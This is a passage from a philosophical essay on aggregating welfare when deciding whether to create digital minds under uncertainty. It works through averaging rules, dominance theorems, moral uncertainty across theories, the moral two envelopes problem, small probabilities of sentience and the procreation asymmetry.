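Here both rules work like a critical level equal to the welfare of the existing people. If a copy is a welfare subject, its expected welfare is +2, so creating it raises either average if the existing people are below 2 and lowers it if they are above 2. A developer who follows either rule therefore has more reason to run the program in a miserable world than in a happy one, even if the program and its effects on everyone else are the same in both. The possible drop in the expected average is also limited. Creating a million copies lowers it only to about 3.0, and no larger batch could bring it below 3.

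### Pooling and Simpson's paradox

The two averages come apart when the choice changes how many subjects exist in some states and not in others. In the following case the two states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000 minds at 2 | 1 mind at 10 | 6 | about 2.0 |
| Option B | 1 mind at 1 | 1,000 minds at 9 | 5 | about 9.0 |

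Average welfare is higher under A than under B in both states: 2 rather than 1 in the first, and 10 rather than 9 in the second. But the pooled average is 2,010/1,001 (about 2) under A and 9,001/1,001 (about 9) under B, so the pooled rule ranks B far above A. The rule therefore violates statewise dominance, even when the average view determines which outcomes are better.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. A drug can have a higher recovery rate than its rival among both mild and severe cases, yet a lower rate overall, if doctors give it mostly to severe cases. The pooled average weights each state by its probability multiplied by the number of subjects in it. Under A, nearly all the weight falls on state 1, where A does worse than it does in state 2. Under B, it falls on state 2, where B does well. Comparing the pooled figures therefore mostly means comparing A in state 1 with B in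 state 2.

Tarsney traces the rule to a suggestion in Thomas's *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016) and gives a smaller counterexample with two equally likely states. Lottery A yields one person at welfare 10 in the first state and nine people at 20 in the second. Lottery B yields nine people at 11 in the first state and one person at 21 in the second. B has the higher average in both states, but its pooled average is 12, compared with 19 for A.

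The pooled rule cannot violate statewise dominance if each state contains the same number of subjects under both options, because the weights are then the same. A developer could therefore use it safely to decide whether to lighten the copies' workload, but using it to decide whether to create them risks violating dominance, because creating them changes the number of subjects.

### One person's welfare in a large or small population

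The expected-average rule respects statewise dominance, because it gives each state a fixed weight, but it violates individual stochastic dominance. Suppose a person, P, is running 999 copies of a program, and the copies are as likely as not to be welfare subjects. In state 1 they are not, so P is the only welfare subject. In state 2 they are, and their lives are neutral, so there are 1,000 welfare subjects.

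| | State 1: P alone | State 2: P and 999 others at 0 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: P's welfare | 0 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Option B: P's welfare | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

A gives P an even chance of 10 or 0, and B gives P an even chance of 9 or 0. A therefore stochastically dominates B for P, and the choice affects no one else. The expected-average rule still ranks B higher, because P's 9 in state 1 counts in full, while P's 10 in state 2 is divided by 1,000. The pooled rule correctly ranks A higher. Since the expected number of subjects is the same for both options, the rule ranks them by expected total welfare, which is 5 under A and 4.5 under B.

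In *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, Gustafsson and Spears (2023) grant that the rule has an advantage over averaging people's expected welfare, because it doesn't require an expected welfare for someone who might never exist. They object that it can oppose the interests of everyone affected. In their case of Ann and Bob, described earlier, Bob is certain to exist and G is stochastically better for him than F, but the expected average is 4 under F and 3 under G. Everyone in the case has positive welfare, so the objection does not depend on where the zero point of welfare lies or on whether any life is worth avoiding.

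Other rules besides averaging also go wrong here by ranking F above G. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, an earlier draft by Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, lists several. One maximizes the expected welfare of whoever is worst off, which is 4 under F and 1 under G. Another adds up welfare within each state and judges an option by its worst state, where the total is 2 under F and 1 under G. A third is the rank-discounted rule, which multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by a fraction β, that of the next worst-off by β², and so on. It ranks F higher only if β is below 0.75, but if the example includes more people like Ann, the same problem arises for any β below 1.

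### The theorem of Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber

In the finished paper, Gustafsson and colleagues turn this counterexample into a proof that dominance leads to addition. They assume that the ranking of prospects is transitive and satisfies six axioms:

- Any two outcomes are comparable when there is no uncertainty.
- Only the levels of welfare matter, and not who has them.
- For a given population, the ranking of outcomes is continuous in people's welfare.
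- There is some level c such that, if everyone is at c, adding one more person at c makes the outcome neither better nor worse.
- The ranking satisfies statewise dominance.
- The ranking satisfies a restricted form of individual stochastic dominance.

The restricted form applies only when the same people exist in each state under both options. Anyone who exists in only some states must have the same welfare in all of those states, whichever option is chosen. Applying the axiom therefore never requires comparing a life with nonexistence.

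The axiom also requires that, to show an option is better for people who are certain to exist, one rearrange its results among equally likely states only in the same way for all of them. The earlier choice was between a coin toss that treats Ann and Bob alike and one that gives a prize to only one of them. Matching Ann's results requires a different rearrangement from matching Bob's, so the axiom leaves an egalitarian free to favor the equal outcomes.

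According to the theorem, a ranking satisfies all six axioms exactly when it follows the general critical-level rule described earlier. That rule orders prospects by the expected sum of g(u) − g(c), for some continuous, increasing function g. The theorem does not assume expected utility theory, either for individuals or for society.

The proof begins by showing that the ranking of two distributions of welfare within a group doesn't depend on who else exists. Suppose it did. Ann and Bob exist for certain, Cal exists only in state 1, and Dee exists only in state 2. An equal split between Ann and Bob is better than an unequal one if Cal exists, and worse if Dee exists. Start with the equal split in both states. By statewise dominance, switching to the unequal split only in state 1 makes the prospect worse, and switching only in state 2 makes it better. But the two changed prospects give Ann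 and Bob the same results in opposite states, so individual dominance implies that they are equally good. This contradicts the previous result.

Averaging passes this test. If the number of people is fixed, raising the group's total always raises the average, whoever else is there. Averaging fails at the next step, which shows that adding a person at level c makes no difference whatever the welfare of the others. Take c to be 2:

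| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | Bob 10 | Bob 2, Ann 2 | 6 |
| Prospect 2 | Bob 2 | Bob 10, Ann 2 | 4 |
| Prospect 3 | Bob 2, Ann 2 | Bob 10, Ann 2 | 4 |
| Prospect 4 | Bob 10, Ann 2 | Bob 2, Ann 2 | 4 |

(The numbers are added here.) Prospects 1 and 2 are equally good by individual dominance, because Bob is certain to exist and has the same chances of 10 and 2 in both. Prospect 3 adds Ann to prospect 2 at a welfare of 2, in the state where Bob is also at 2, and by the fourth axiom this makes no difference. Prospects 3 and 4 differ only in the state in which Bob gets his 10, so they are equally good too. It follows that 1 and 4 are equally good. Since they match in state 2, adding Ann at 2 in state 1, where Bob is at 10, must make no difference. On the average view it makes a large difference, because the average drops from 10 to 6. The last column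 shows that the expected-average rule departs from the argument between prospects 3 and 4.

A fixed critical level c makes populations of different sizes comparable, because adding people at c to the smaller population until the numbers match makes it neither better nor worse. A 1960 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that a population's value within each state is a sum over its members.

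The last step of the proof adds across states by moving all the welfare into one state. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Ann exists only in state 1, at 5, and Bob exists only in state 2, at 7. Adding Bob to state 1 at the critical level of 2 leaves the prospect equally good. He is now certain to exist, so swapping his 2 and his 7 also leaves it equally good. State 1 now has Ann at 5 and Bob at 7, and state 2 has only Bob at 2, who adds nothing to the sum. Prospects can therefore be ranked by their sums within one state. The method extends to any probabilities that are rational numbers. The batch case, for example, would have ten equally likely states: three with good lives, five with no welfare subjects and two with bad lives.

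Each rival has to give up at least one axiom:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pooled average | Statewise dominance |
| Expected average | Restricted individual dominance |
| Expected welfare of the worst-off person | Restricted individual dominance |
| Expected rank-discounted sum | Restricted individual dominance |
| Total welfare in the worst state | Both kinds of dominance |
| Expected sum with a range of critical levels | Comparability, and a single neutral level for additions |

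Judging options by their worst state mildly violates statewise dominance. An improvement in any other state should make the option better, but it leaves the score unchanged.

The last rule in the table allows one option to be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) studies a framework for such rankings that keeps the independence axiom. In this framework, one prospect is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every measure of value in some set. If the set included every critical level from 0 to 5, creating the batch would be better on measures with critical levels below 2 and worse on those with levels above 2, so the two options would be unranked. Gustafsson and colleagues object that people with incomplete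 rankings can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. They add that refusing to compare different populations would mean that preventing severe climate change is no better than allowing it, since different people would exist in each case.

The theorem is probably weakest in its effect on egalitarians. No single axiom conflicts with favoring the coin toss that leaves Ann and Bob equal, but the six together imply that the two tosses are equally good. An egalitarian who finds every axiom plausible therefore learns that they cannot all be true, but not which to reject. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that readers can take such a result as an argument for the rule or as a warning about it.

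The theorem also does not fix the critical level, c. Someone who wants to avoid creating the batch when existing people are at welfare level 4 can set c at 4 without violating either dominance condition. But c would then have to stay at 4 even if existing people became happier or more miserable, and an averager thinks it should change with their welfare.

### Variable-value views

A compromise is to give extra lives a lot of weight when few people exist and little when many do. The philosopher Thomas Hurka described such a view in 1983. It values a population at its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises toward a limit as the population grows. This is roughly how the total view values small populations and how the average view values very large ones.

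Suppose the function is n/(n + 3,000), where n is the number of subjects. The value of an outcome is then its total welfare divided by n + 3,000, as if averaging over 3,000 extra people with neutral lives. With 1,000 existing people at 4, creating none has a value of 1 and creating the batch has an expected value of 1.1, so creation is better. With 100,000 existing people at 4, creating none has a value of about 3.88 and creating the batch has an expected value of about 3.87, so creation is worse. Each existing person's welfare and the copies' prospects are the same in both cases.

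Taking expected values preserves statewise dominance, but P's case is still a problem because the view still ranks B above A, though by a much smaller margin than averaging does. P's 9 in state 1 is worth 9/3,001, or about 0.0030, and P's 10 in state 2 is worth 10/4,000, or 0.0025.

A limit on the value of numbers might seem to help with risky gambles, but Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that it isn't enough. If an aggregation rule assigns outcomes values with no upper limit, then for any good outcome x, any terrible outcome y and any probability p below 1, there is a prize z good enough that

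p × V(y) + (1 − p) × V(z) > V(x).

The gamble can thus be almost certain to produce y and still have a higher expected value than x for certain. For averaging, the prize has to come from higher welfare per life, because adding lives at the same level does not raise the average. The expected-average rule therefore rejects the earlier gamble, whose prize was 1.2 million lives at +20. But if the prize is a single life at +20,000, still with a probability of 0.001, the gamble has an expected average of about 10.01 and is better than 1,000 lives at +10 for certain.

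Hurka's view has the same problem, because it limits the contribution of numbers but not of average welfare. The average view would avoid this problem if there were a maximum to how well any life could go. The total view would also need a maximum population. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are skeptical of theories that put an upper limit on value, but they say their results may be some reason to reconsider such theories. It would be unsafe to assume that a limit drawn from human lives applies to digital minds, whose welfare might extend far beyond the human range, as Shulman and Bostrom argue.

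### Solipsism and small populations

P's welfare counts a thousand times as much in one state as in the other because the first state has fewer subjects. Tarsney applies the same arithmetic to solipsism, the hypothesis that only oneself exists and everyone else is imaginary. Solipsism is very improbable, but if it is true, the population is one and a person can raise average welfare by looking after herself.

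In Tarsney's example, Ava gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others are real, she believes there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects. Tarsney gets a figure of this size by assuming that only mammals count and that 100 billion of them, each living for about a year, have been alive at any time in the last 66 million years. The generous option then adds a million units, which raises the average by 10⁻¹². The selfish option raises the average by 1 if solipsism is true, so its expected value is about 10⁻⁹. This is a thousand times the expected value of the generous option, although Ava is almost certain that the selfish option does only a millionth as much good.

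The result depends on not dismissing solipsism altogether. Tarsney suggests giving a probability of at least 0.1 to being fundamentally mistaken about what the world is like, and at least a tenth of that to hypotheses somebody has already thought of. These hypotheses then share at least 0.01, and he sees no good reason to make solipsism millions of times less likely than the rest. He says these are rough guesses, but Ava's selfishness would be the better option at any probability of solipsism above about one in a trillion.

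Variable-value views reduce the effect without removing it. Tarsney tries a version of Hurka's view in which the weight of numbers levels off at around a billion people. It still implies that, with 10²² subjects in the real world and the same doubt about solipsism, each person should count her own interests at least 10,000 times as much as anyone else's. Rank-discounted rules can do even worse than averaging, because if solipsism is true, one is the worst-off person in the universe and one's own welfare gets the greatest weight.

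Tarsney's argument applies beyond solipsism to any uncertainty about population size, and he mentions uncertainty over whether relatively simple AI systems are sentient. Suppose 1,000 people and a billion programs exist, and the programs have a 0.99 probability of being welfare subjects. A unit of welfare for one person raises the average by 0.001 if the programs are not welfare subjects, which gives an expected gain of about 0.00001. A unit for each of a thousand programs raises the average by about a millionth if the programs are welfare subjects. The rule therefore ranks one unit for one person about ten times as high as a unit each for a thousand programs that are almost certainly sentient. By expected total welfare, the programs' gain is worth 990 times as much as the person's.

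### Replies for an averager

An averager could ignore very improbable hypotheses. This would solve the problem of solipsism, but not that of the billion programs, where the troublesome hypothesis has a probability of 0.01. Tarsney makes the same point about the long-term future. An averager who gives a 0.01 probability to a universe with only 10²⁰ subjects, and 0.99 to one with 10⁵⁰, should base nearly every decision on the smaller universe.

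Changing whose welfare is averaged helps somewhat. Hurka distinguished eleven versions of the average view. One counts only present and future people, which leaves out the vast number of past animals. Another averages welfare at each moment and then adds up the averages, so only the number alive at one time matters. Both make Ava less selfish. Two of Hurka's versions avoid the problem completely, but he showed that they are implausible for other reasons.

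The pooled-average rule also removes the problem. A unit of welfare adds the same amount to the expected total whoever receives it, and dividing by the expected population doesn't change the comparison if Ava's choice doesn't affect who exists. However, the rule violates statewise dominance in decisions about creation.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, keeps the expected-average rule but changes the probabilities. It uses the self-indication assumption, according to which one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. The probability of a state then rises in proportion to its population, which cancels the division by population in the average. For Ava, a universe with 10¹⁸ subjects would become so much more likely than solipsism that generosity would be better. One problem is that the assumption also favors hypotheses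 on which infinitely many people exist, and on those hypotheses no act changes the average. The assumption also does not help in P's case, where the two states are equally likely, because we can suppose that P has already taken his or her own existence into account in reaching those probabilities. The expected-average rule then still ranks B above A.

The averager's remaining option is to reject individual stochastic dominance, which she might justify by appealing to the veil of ignorance. A selfish person who does not know who she will be has an even chance of being in state 1, where she is certain to be P, or state 2, where she has a one in a thousand chance of being P. She would choose B. But P is not behind a veil, and the reason for choosing B is that one might be one of the 999 copies, who have neutral lives and nothing to gain or lose from the choice.

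## Uncertain theories and uncertain moral weights, 2017 to 2025

Adding up welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion, and averaging it can go against the interests of the only person affected. A developer may therefore have to decide whether to create digital minds while unsure which aggregation rule is right.

She could follow the theory she finds likeliest, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that if her credence (degree of belief) in her favorite theory is only 10 percent, she may choose an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse. The approach also depends on how we count theories, since splitting the total view into several versions could make a different theory the likeliest. Greaves and Ord prefer to treat doubt about theories like doubt about facts. They calculate an option's expected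 moral value by multiplying its value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the results. They apply the method only to theories that assign numerical values and rank all outcomes.

### How the total view comes to prevail

Suppose 1,000 people exist at welfare 4, and a developer can add N digital minds that are certain to have welfare +1. She has credence 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in the average view. To combine the two views, she needs a common scale. Raising each existing person's welfare by one unit adds 1,000 to the total and 1 to the average, so multiplying the average by 1,000 gives that improvement the same value under both views.

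On the total view, creating the minds adds N to total welfare. On the average view, it lowers the average from 4 toward 1, and the scaled loss is 3,000N/(1,000 + N), which stays below 3,000 however large N is.

| Minds added | Gain on the total view | Loss on the average view | Change in expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −1,250 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 | −1,760 |
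| 26,000 | 26,000 | about 2,889 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 2,970 | about +7,327 |

Creating the minds is better once N exceeds 26,000, even though the developer is 90 percent confident that doing so makes the outcome worse. Lowering her credence in the total view to 0.01 raises the threshold only to 296,000.

Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering". They find the same pattern when credence is divided among the total view, the average view, Hurka's variable-value views, and views that count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. The total view's gain grows without limit as the added population grows, while the losses on the other views stay bounded. They also say that every increase in population strengthens the case for the option the total view favors. The first few thousand minds in the table are an exception because they lower the average quickly, but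 once creation ranks higher, adding more minds never reverses the ranking.

Greaves and Ord test whether this could happen with realistic numbers by comparing the total view with one that counts only existing people. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born per century, and that the present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is then 99 times its net loss on the other view, so the total view prevails if credence in it is more than about 1 percent of credence in the other view.

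Creating more minds can also strengthen the case against creation. Suppose the developer moves 0.05 of her credence from the average view to a critical-level view with c = 4. Each mind at +1 now adds 0.1 × 1 on the total view and subtracts 0.05 × 3 on the critical-level view, for a net change of −0.05. Creation is also worse on the average view, so no number of minds makes it better overall. Greaves and Ord explain that credences in several critical-level views, including the total view, work like credence in a single critical-level view whose level is the average of the separate levels, weighted by credence. Here that level is about 1.33, slightly above the minds' welfare. Greaves and Ord expect future people to live well above any plausible average of this kind, but they accept that mediocre lives could reverse their conclusion. A developer who runs many minds with minimal resources could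 easily create such lives.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that views that weigh good and bad lives asymmetrically are also unbounded. In the batch case, each copy adds an expected value of +1 on the total view and −2 on a view that counts only bad lives. If the developer's credence in the second view is more than half her credence in the total view, a larger batch makes the combined result worse.

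### Choosing a common scale

The threshold of 26,000 depends on multiplying the average by 1,000. Without that factor, creating any number of minds would be better. With a factor of a million, the threshold would be about 27 million minds.

The factor of 1,000 comes from what Greaves and Ord call a content-based comparison. This method takes a case to which two theories seem to assign the same value and uses it to put the theories on a common scale in all other cases. It works most naturally for the total view and a view that counts only existing people, since both include the same benefits to those people.

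For the average view, the right scaling factor is less clear. Greaves and Ord consider adding one below-average life to larger and larger existing populations. The average falls by less each time, while the gain on the total view stays the same, so the total view eventually prevails. Hurka's view works the opposite way, resembling the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. But Greaves and Ord assume that the scale stays fixed as the existing population grows. The factor used earlier was 1,000 because 1,000 people existed. With M people, the same reasoning gives a factor of M, and the scaled loss from adding one mind at +1 stays close to 3 however large M is. At a credence of 0.1 in the total view, that view then never prevails. This doesn't affect the earlier table, where the existing population is fixed, but the result for large existing populations depends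 on a choice of scale that a supporter of averaging could reasonably reject.

*Range normalization* gives each theory the same distance between its best and worst options, regardless of its content. With only two options, creating and not creating, that distance is 1 on both views. Creation therefore scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for every N, and the result always matches the view in which the developer has more credence.

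However, adding an irrelevant option can change the answer. Suppose the developer is considering creating 100,000 minds at +1, and someone adds a third option of creating nobody and lowering each existing person's welfare by 100. Neither theory recommends this option, but it widens the range of totals to 200,000 and the range of averages to 100. Creation then gains 0.5 on the total view and loses only about 0.03 on the average view. Its score becomes 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.03, or about +0.02, so creating the minds now ranks above creating none.

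Variance normalization equalizes the spread of each theory's values instead of the distance between the extremes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to it. One advantage is that it can apply to theories with no best or worst outcome. Normalizing over all possible options instead of the available ones would prevent the third option from changing the result, but Greaves and Ord say that the set of all possible options is hard to define precisely. They conclude that whether the total view prevails under methods like these depends on the details.

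### Dominance across theories

One option dominates another across theories if it is at least as good on every theory in which the developer has some credence and better on at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require a common scale across theories. Suppose the existing people have a welfare level of 4 and the new minds are certain to have a level of 10. Creation is better on the total view, the average view, and any critical-level view with a critical level c below 10. On a view that counts only existing people, the two options are equally good, which doesn't prevent dominance.

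If each mind has welfare of +1, the total and average views conflict, so neither option dominates. In the batch case, creation is worse even on a critical-level view with c at 3, but better on the total view. Any credence in a conflicting theory prevents dominance. Philosophers have defended theories on both sides of most decisions about adding lives, so the dominance principle seldom settles whether to create digital minds.

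It is more useful for testing methods of handling uncertainty. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that several methods that avoid comparing value between theories, including My Favourite Theory and variance normalization, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value on every theory the person takes seriously. A simple illustration uses three theories with equal credence and three separate decisions about running a batch:

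| | Run batch 1 | Run batch 2 | Run batch 3 | Run all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Theory B | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Theory C | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Each batch is worth running on two of the three theories. If the developer normalizes each decision separately, the size of the loss on the remaining theory no longer counts, so she runs every batch. All three theories rank that outcome below running none. Maximizing expected moral value on a fixed scale avoids this, because each batch then has an expected value of −1/3. This is a strong reason to compare theories on some common scale, but it doesn't show which scale is right.

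### Two envelopes

The problem of scale comes up again when the developer is sure of the total view but not of how much welfare a digital mind can have. Suppose its capacity is equally likely to be 10 times or one tenth of a human's. Its expected weight is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 5.05 humans. But a human's capacity is equally likely to be one tenth or 10 times the digital mind's, so a human's expected weight is 5.05 digital minds.

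| | Digital mind has the larger capacity | Human has the larger capacity | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human as the unit: human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human as the unit: digital mind | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Digital mind as the unit: human | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Digital mind as the unit: digital mind | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratios and probabilities are the same in both calculations. Changing the unit divides every number in the first column by 10 and multiplies every number in the second by 10, so the second state counts for 100 times as much relative to the first. This can reverse a decision about whether to create a digital mind. If creating one mind with a full, good life reduces existing people's welfare by two human units, its expected net value is 5.05 − 2 = 3.05 in human units, but 1 − 2 × 5.05 = −9.1 in digital units.

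The moral two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain half or double the amount, for an expected 1.25 times what you have, so it seems you should always switch. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) points out that if the amounts are $10 and $20, "the amount I have" refers to $20 when switching loses and $10 when switching gains. Switching therefore either gains or loses $10.

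In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that the moral version of the two envelopes problem has a solution only if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose welfare depends on the firing of certain neurons, which we have measured in humans but not in elephants. We then know the human value and can calculate the expected value for elephants in the same units. But if we don't know whether to count every individual equally or to count larger brains more, we are uncertain between theories of value, and we can multiply all the numbers on either theory by 1,000 without changing what it recommends. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which supporters of each theory bargain over resources. Such bargaining is easier to apply to a research budget than to a single decision about whether to run a program.

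St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defends using human welfare as the unit for moral weights. We know how bad our own suffering is by having it, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make a headache worse. The uncertainty is therefore about how far other beings share what we already value in ourselves. St. Jules adds that a unit based on another being fails if that being might have no welfare, because a human's weight relative to it could then be infinite or undefined. This problem applies to the batch case, where there is a 0.5 probability that the batch contains no welfare subjects.

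Even so, human experience doesn't provide a single unit. St. Jules considers someone who thinks a given pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a given unsatisfied preference. Each then has an expected weight of 1.25 when the other is used as the unit. He suggests calculating separately from each reference point and combining the results with something like Tomasik's parliament. Shiller suggests linking theories through judgments they share. If simple pleasures matter for exactly the same reasons under two theories, and autonomy also matters under one of them, simple pleasures can serve as the common unit.

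Other writers object that an alien could use its own experience in the same way. In a comment on Shiller's essay, Lukas Finnveden notes that the human would conclude that the alien matters more in expectation, and the alien would conclude the reverse. He also imagines someone who has lost all memory of experience and is indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien. This person would accept a penny to help the human. Once they remembered what human experience is like and adopted it as the unit, they would pay two pennies to help the alien instead, so they would predictably lose money.

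Shiller replies that this indifference is hard to sustain. A person who thinks the alien's welfare is equally likely to be half or double the human's, whatever the human's turns out to be, must usually have expected higher values for the alien from the start. St. Jules replies that humans always start with human experience. He accepts that an AI could start without it, and suggests that such an AI use a parliament.

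These replies are more convincing for chickens than for digital minds. Unlike a chicken, a digital mind might be able to calculate moral weights in its own units. It could then agree with a human about every public fact and still reach the opposite priorities. Shiller says that the two would have different evidence, which may explain the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. He also would not simply apply the project's method, which estimates welfare from behavior and brains, to nonbiological systems. So even if the human unit is correct, it is unclear what numbers to put in the table.

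A commenter in *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything except expectational utilitarianism?* suggests avoiding the problem by maximizing the median, because the median of a ratio is the inverse of the median of the inverted ratio. If the digital mind's relative capacity could be 0.1, 1 or 10 with equal probability, the median is 1 in either unit. But the median ignores how good or bad the extremes are. In the batch case, the median total is 0 whether the bad lives have welfare of −10 or −10 million.

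### Small chances of sentience

Large numbers can also make up for a low probability that each being has any welfare. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) first considers beings that are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain, but have little welfare each. On the total view, a large enough population of ants with slightly good lives is better than a small human population. Sebo calls this version of the repugnant conclusion the rebugnant conclusion. Microbes are very unlikely to be sentient, but they are so numerous that they could still take priority over humans if we maximize expected total welfare, an implication he calls Pascal's bugging.

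This second name refers to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you trust him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. With digital minds, the large number comes from copying. Suppose a program has a one in a billion chance of being sentient, and its welfare would be +1 if it were. A trillion copies then have an expected total welfare of 1,000, the same as 1,000 people who are certain to be at +1. If either all the copies are sentient or none are, creating them will almost certainly produce no welfare.

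Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, though they may be able to avoid some of the consequences in practice. We know little about how to improve the lives of insects or microbes. Helping humans may also do more good in the long run, since humanity will probably determine how many other beings exist and how well they live. But he distinguishes having no knowledge from having very little. Suppose that each of the trillion copies, if sentient, has a 0.51 probability of welfare +10 and a 0.49 probability of −10. The expected total is +200, even though the developer has almost no idea whether the copies' lives would be good.

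Some people take such results as evidence against the principles that imply them. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that certain ethical principles, if correct, would require giving humanity a radically lower priority, and note that a reader may find this absurd enough to reject the principles. Sebo answers that bias would make us find the conclusion implausible even if it were true. This is a fair warning about relying on intuition, but it isn't evidence for the conclusion.

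A more limited reply keeps the total view but rounds very small probabilities of sentience down to zero. (Risk aversion can also change the result without ignoring any probability.) Sebo (2025) himself sets such a threshold in *The moral circle*, arguing that we owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible probability of mattering. Greaves and Ord are also open to modifying expected value for extremely small probabilities, as long as buying ordinary insurance still makes sense. They don't think this would defeat their argument, because the total view probably deserves a credence of at least 1 percent. Rounding down likewise gives no reason to ignore a digital mind with a 5 or 10 percent chance of being conscious.

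The result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the developer ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, and a program would be sentient on any of 500 detailed theories of consciousness, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The developer would ignore every theory if it considered them separately, even though together they give the program a one in 200 probability of being sentient, well above the limit. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the limit to the overall probability of sentience and explain why that is the right level of detail.

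Rounding down also violates statewise dominance. Suppose a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, and a setting would cause a trillion copies agony if it were. The developer can turn the setting off with no downside. Doing so is better if the program is sentient and equally good if it isn't, so it dominates leaving the setting on. But rounding the probability down to zero makes the two options equally good. The developer could restore dominance by using the ignored states to break ties, but if turning the setting off reduced existing people's welfare even trivially, she would still have to leave it on, however many copies there were.

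## When good lives give no reason to create, 2019 to 2024

On the total, average and critical-level views, the fact that a life would be good enough can be a reason to create it. Many people think it never is. A couple who could have a happy child and decide not to seem to have done nothing wrong, but it seems wrong to have a child whose life would be short and full of pain. In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl (2017) states these judgments as two claims. If a person would be miserable, that is a strong moral reason not to create them, but if a person would be happy, that is no moral reason to create them. Earl means reasons that can make an act obligatory, so creating happy people might still be admirable. Jan Narveson first paired the claims in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named the pair "the Asymmetry" in 1981.

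The claims are hard to combine, because if merely possible people matter morally, both their happiness and their misery should count, and if they don't, neither should. Melinda Roberts answers that everyone matters, but that missing out on a good life counts only for people who exist. Earl repeats Johann Frick's complaint that nothing supports this answer except the asymmetry itself. The asymmetry also has a more practical gap, because it covers only lives we know will be good or bad.

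### An argument from dominance

Suppose a developer accepts the asymmetry and gives good lives a value of zero. The batch case then looks like this:

| | Good lives (0.3) | No welfare subjects (0.5) | Bad lives (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the batch | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Create none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Creating none is at least as good in every state and better in one, so it statewise dominates creating the batch. This would hold even if the probability of bad lives were one in a trillion and the good lives were blissful. By the same reasoning, not having a child would dominate having one in nearly every case.

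In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) describes a coin toss that decides the welfare of a possible person, Eve. Her welfare will be 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. A rule that minimizes expected harm forbids creating her, because creating her would harm her only if the coin landed on its edge, but not creating her harms nobody. Thomas regards this as a radical form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and thinks few people who accept the asymmetry would want it.

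The dominance argument depends on the table giving good lives a value of zero. According to the asymmetry, creating good lives is not better than creating nobody. The table makes the stronger assumption that the two are exactly equally good. The argument requires this because an option can dominate only if it is at least as good in every state. But the two can't be exactly equal, because if creating 1,000 lives at +10 were exactly as good as creating nobody, and creating 1,000 lives at +20 were too, then the two batches would be equally good, even though every copy is better off in the second.

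*Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) takes this reasoning from John Broome. Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid the problem by treating creating good lives as incomparable with creating none, meaning neither better, worse, nor exactly as good. Creating none is then not at least as good as creating the batch in the state where their lives are good, so the dominance argument fails.

The argument might seem easy to repair with a weaker test, on which an option is better if it is better in some state and not worse in any. Creating none would pass. However, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, point out that tests of this form lead to cycles when some outcomes are incomparable, and they credit MacAskill with the observation. Here is an illustration with one possible mind, where a dash means that the mind doesn't exist:

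| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | – |
| Option 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Option 3 | – | 2 |
| Option 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each option is better than the one below it in one state and incomparable with it in the other, and option 4 compares with option 1 in the same way. The weaker test therefore ranks the options in a cycle, with each above the next and option 4 above option 1, so it can't be a sound principle of betterness.

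### From a gamble to a certain mixture

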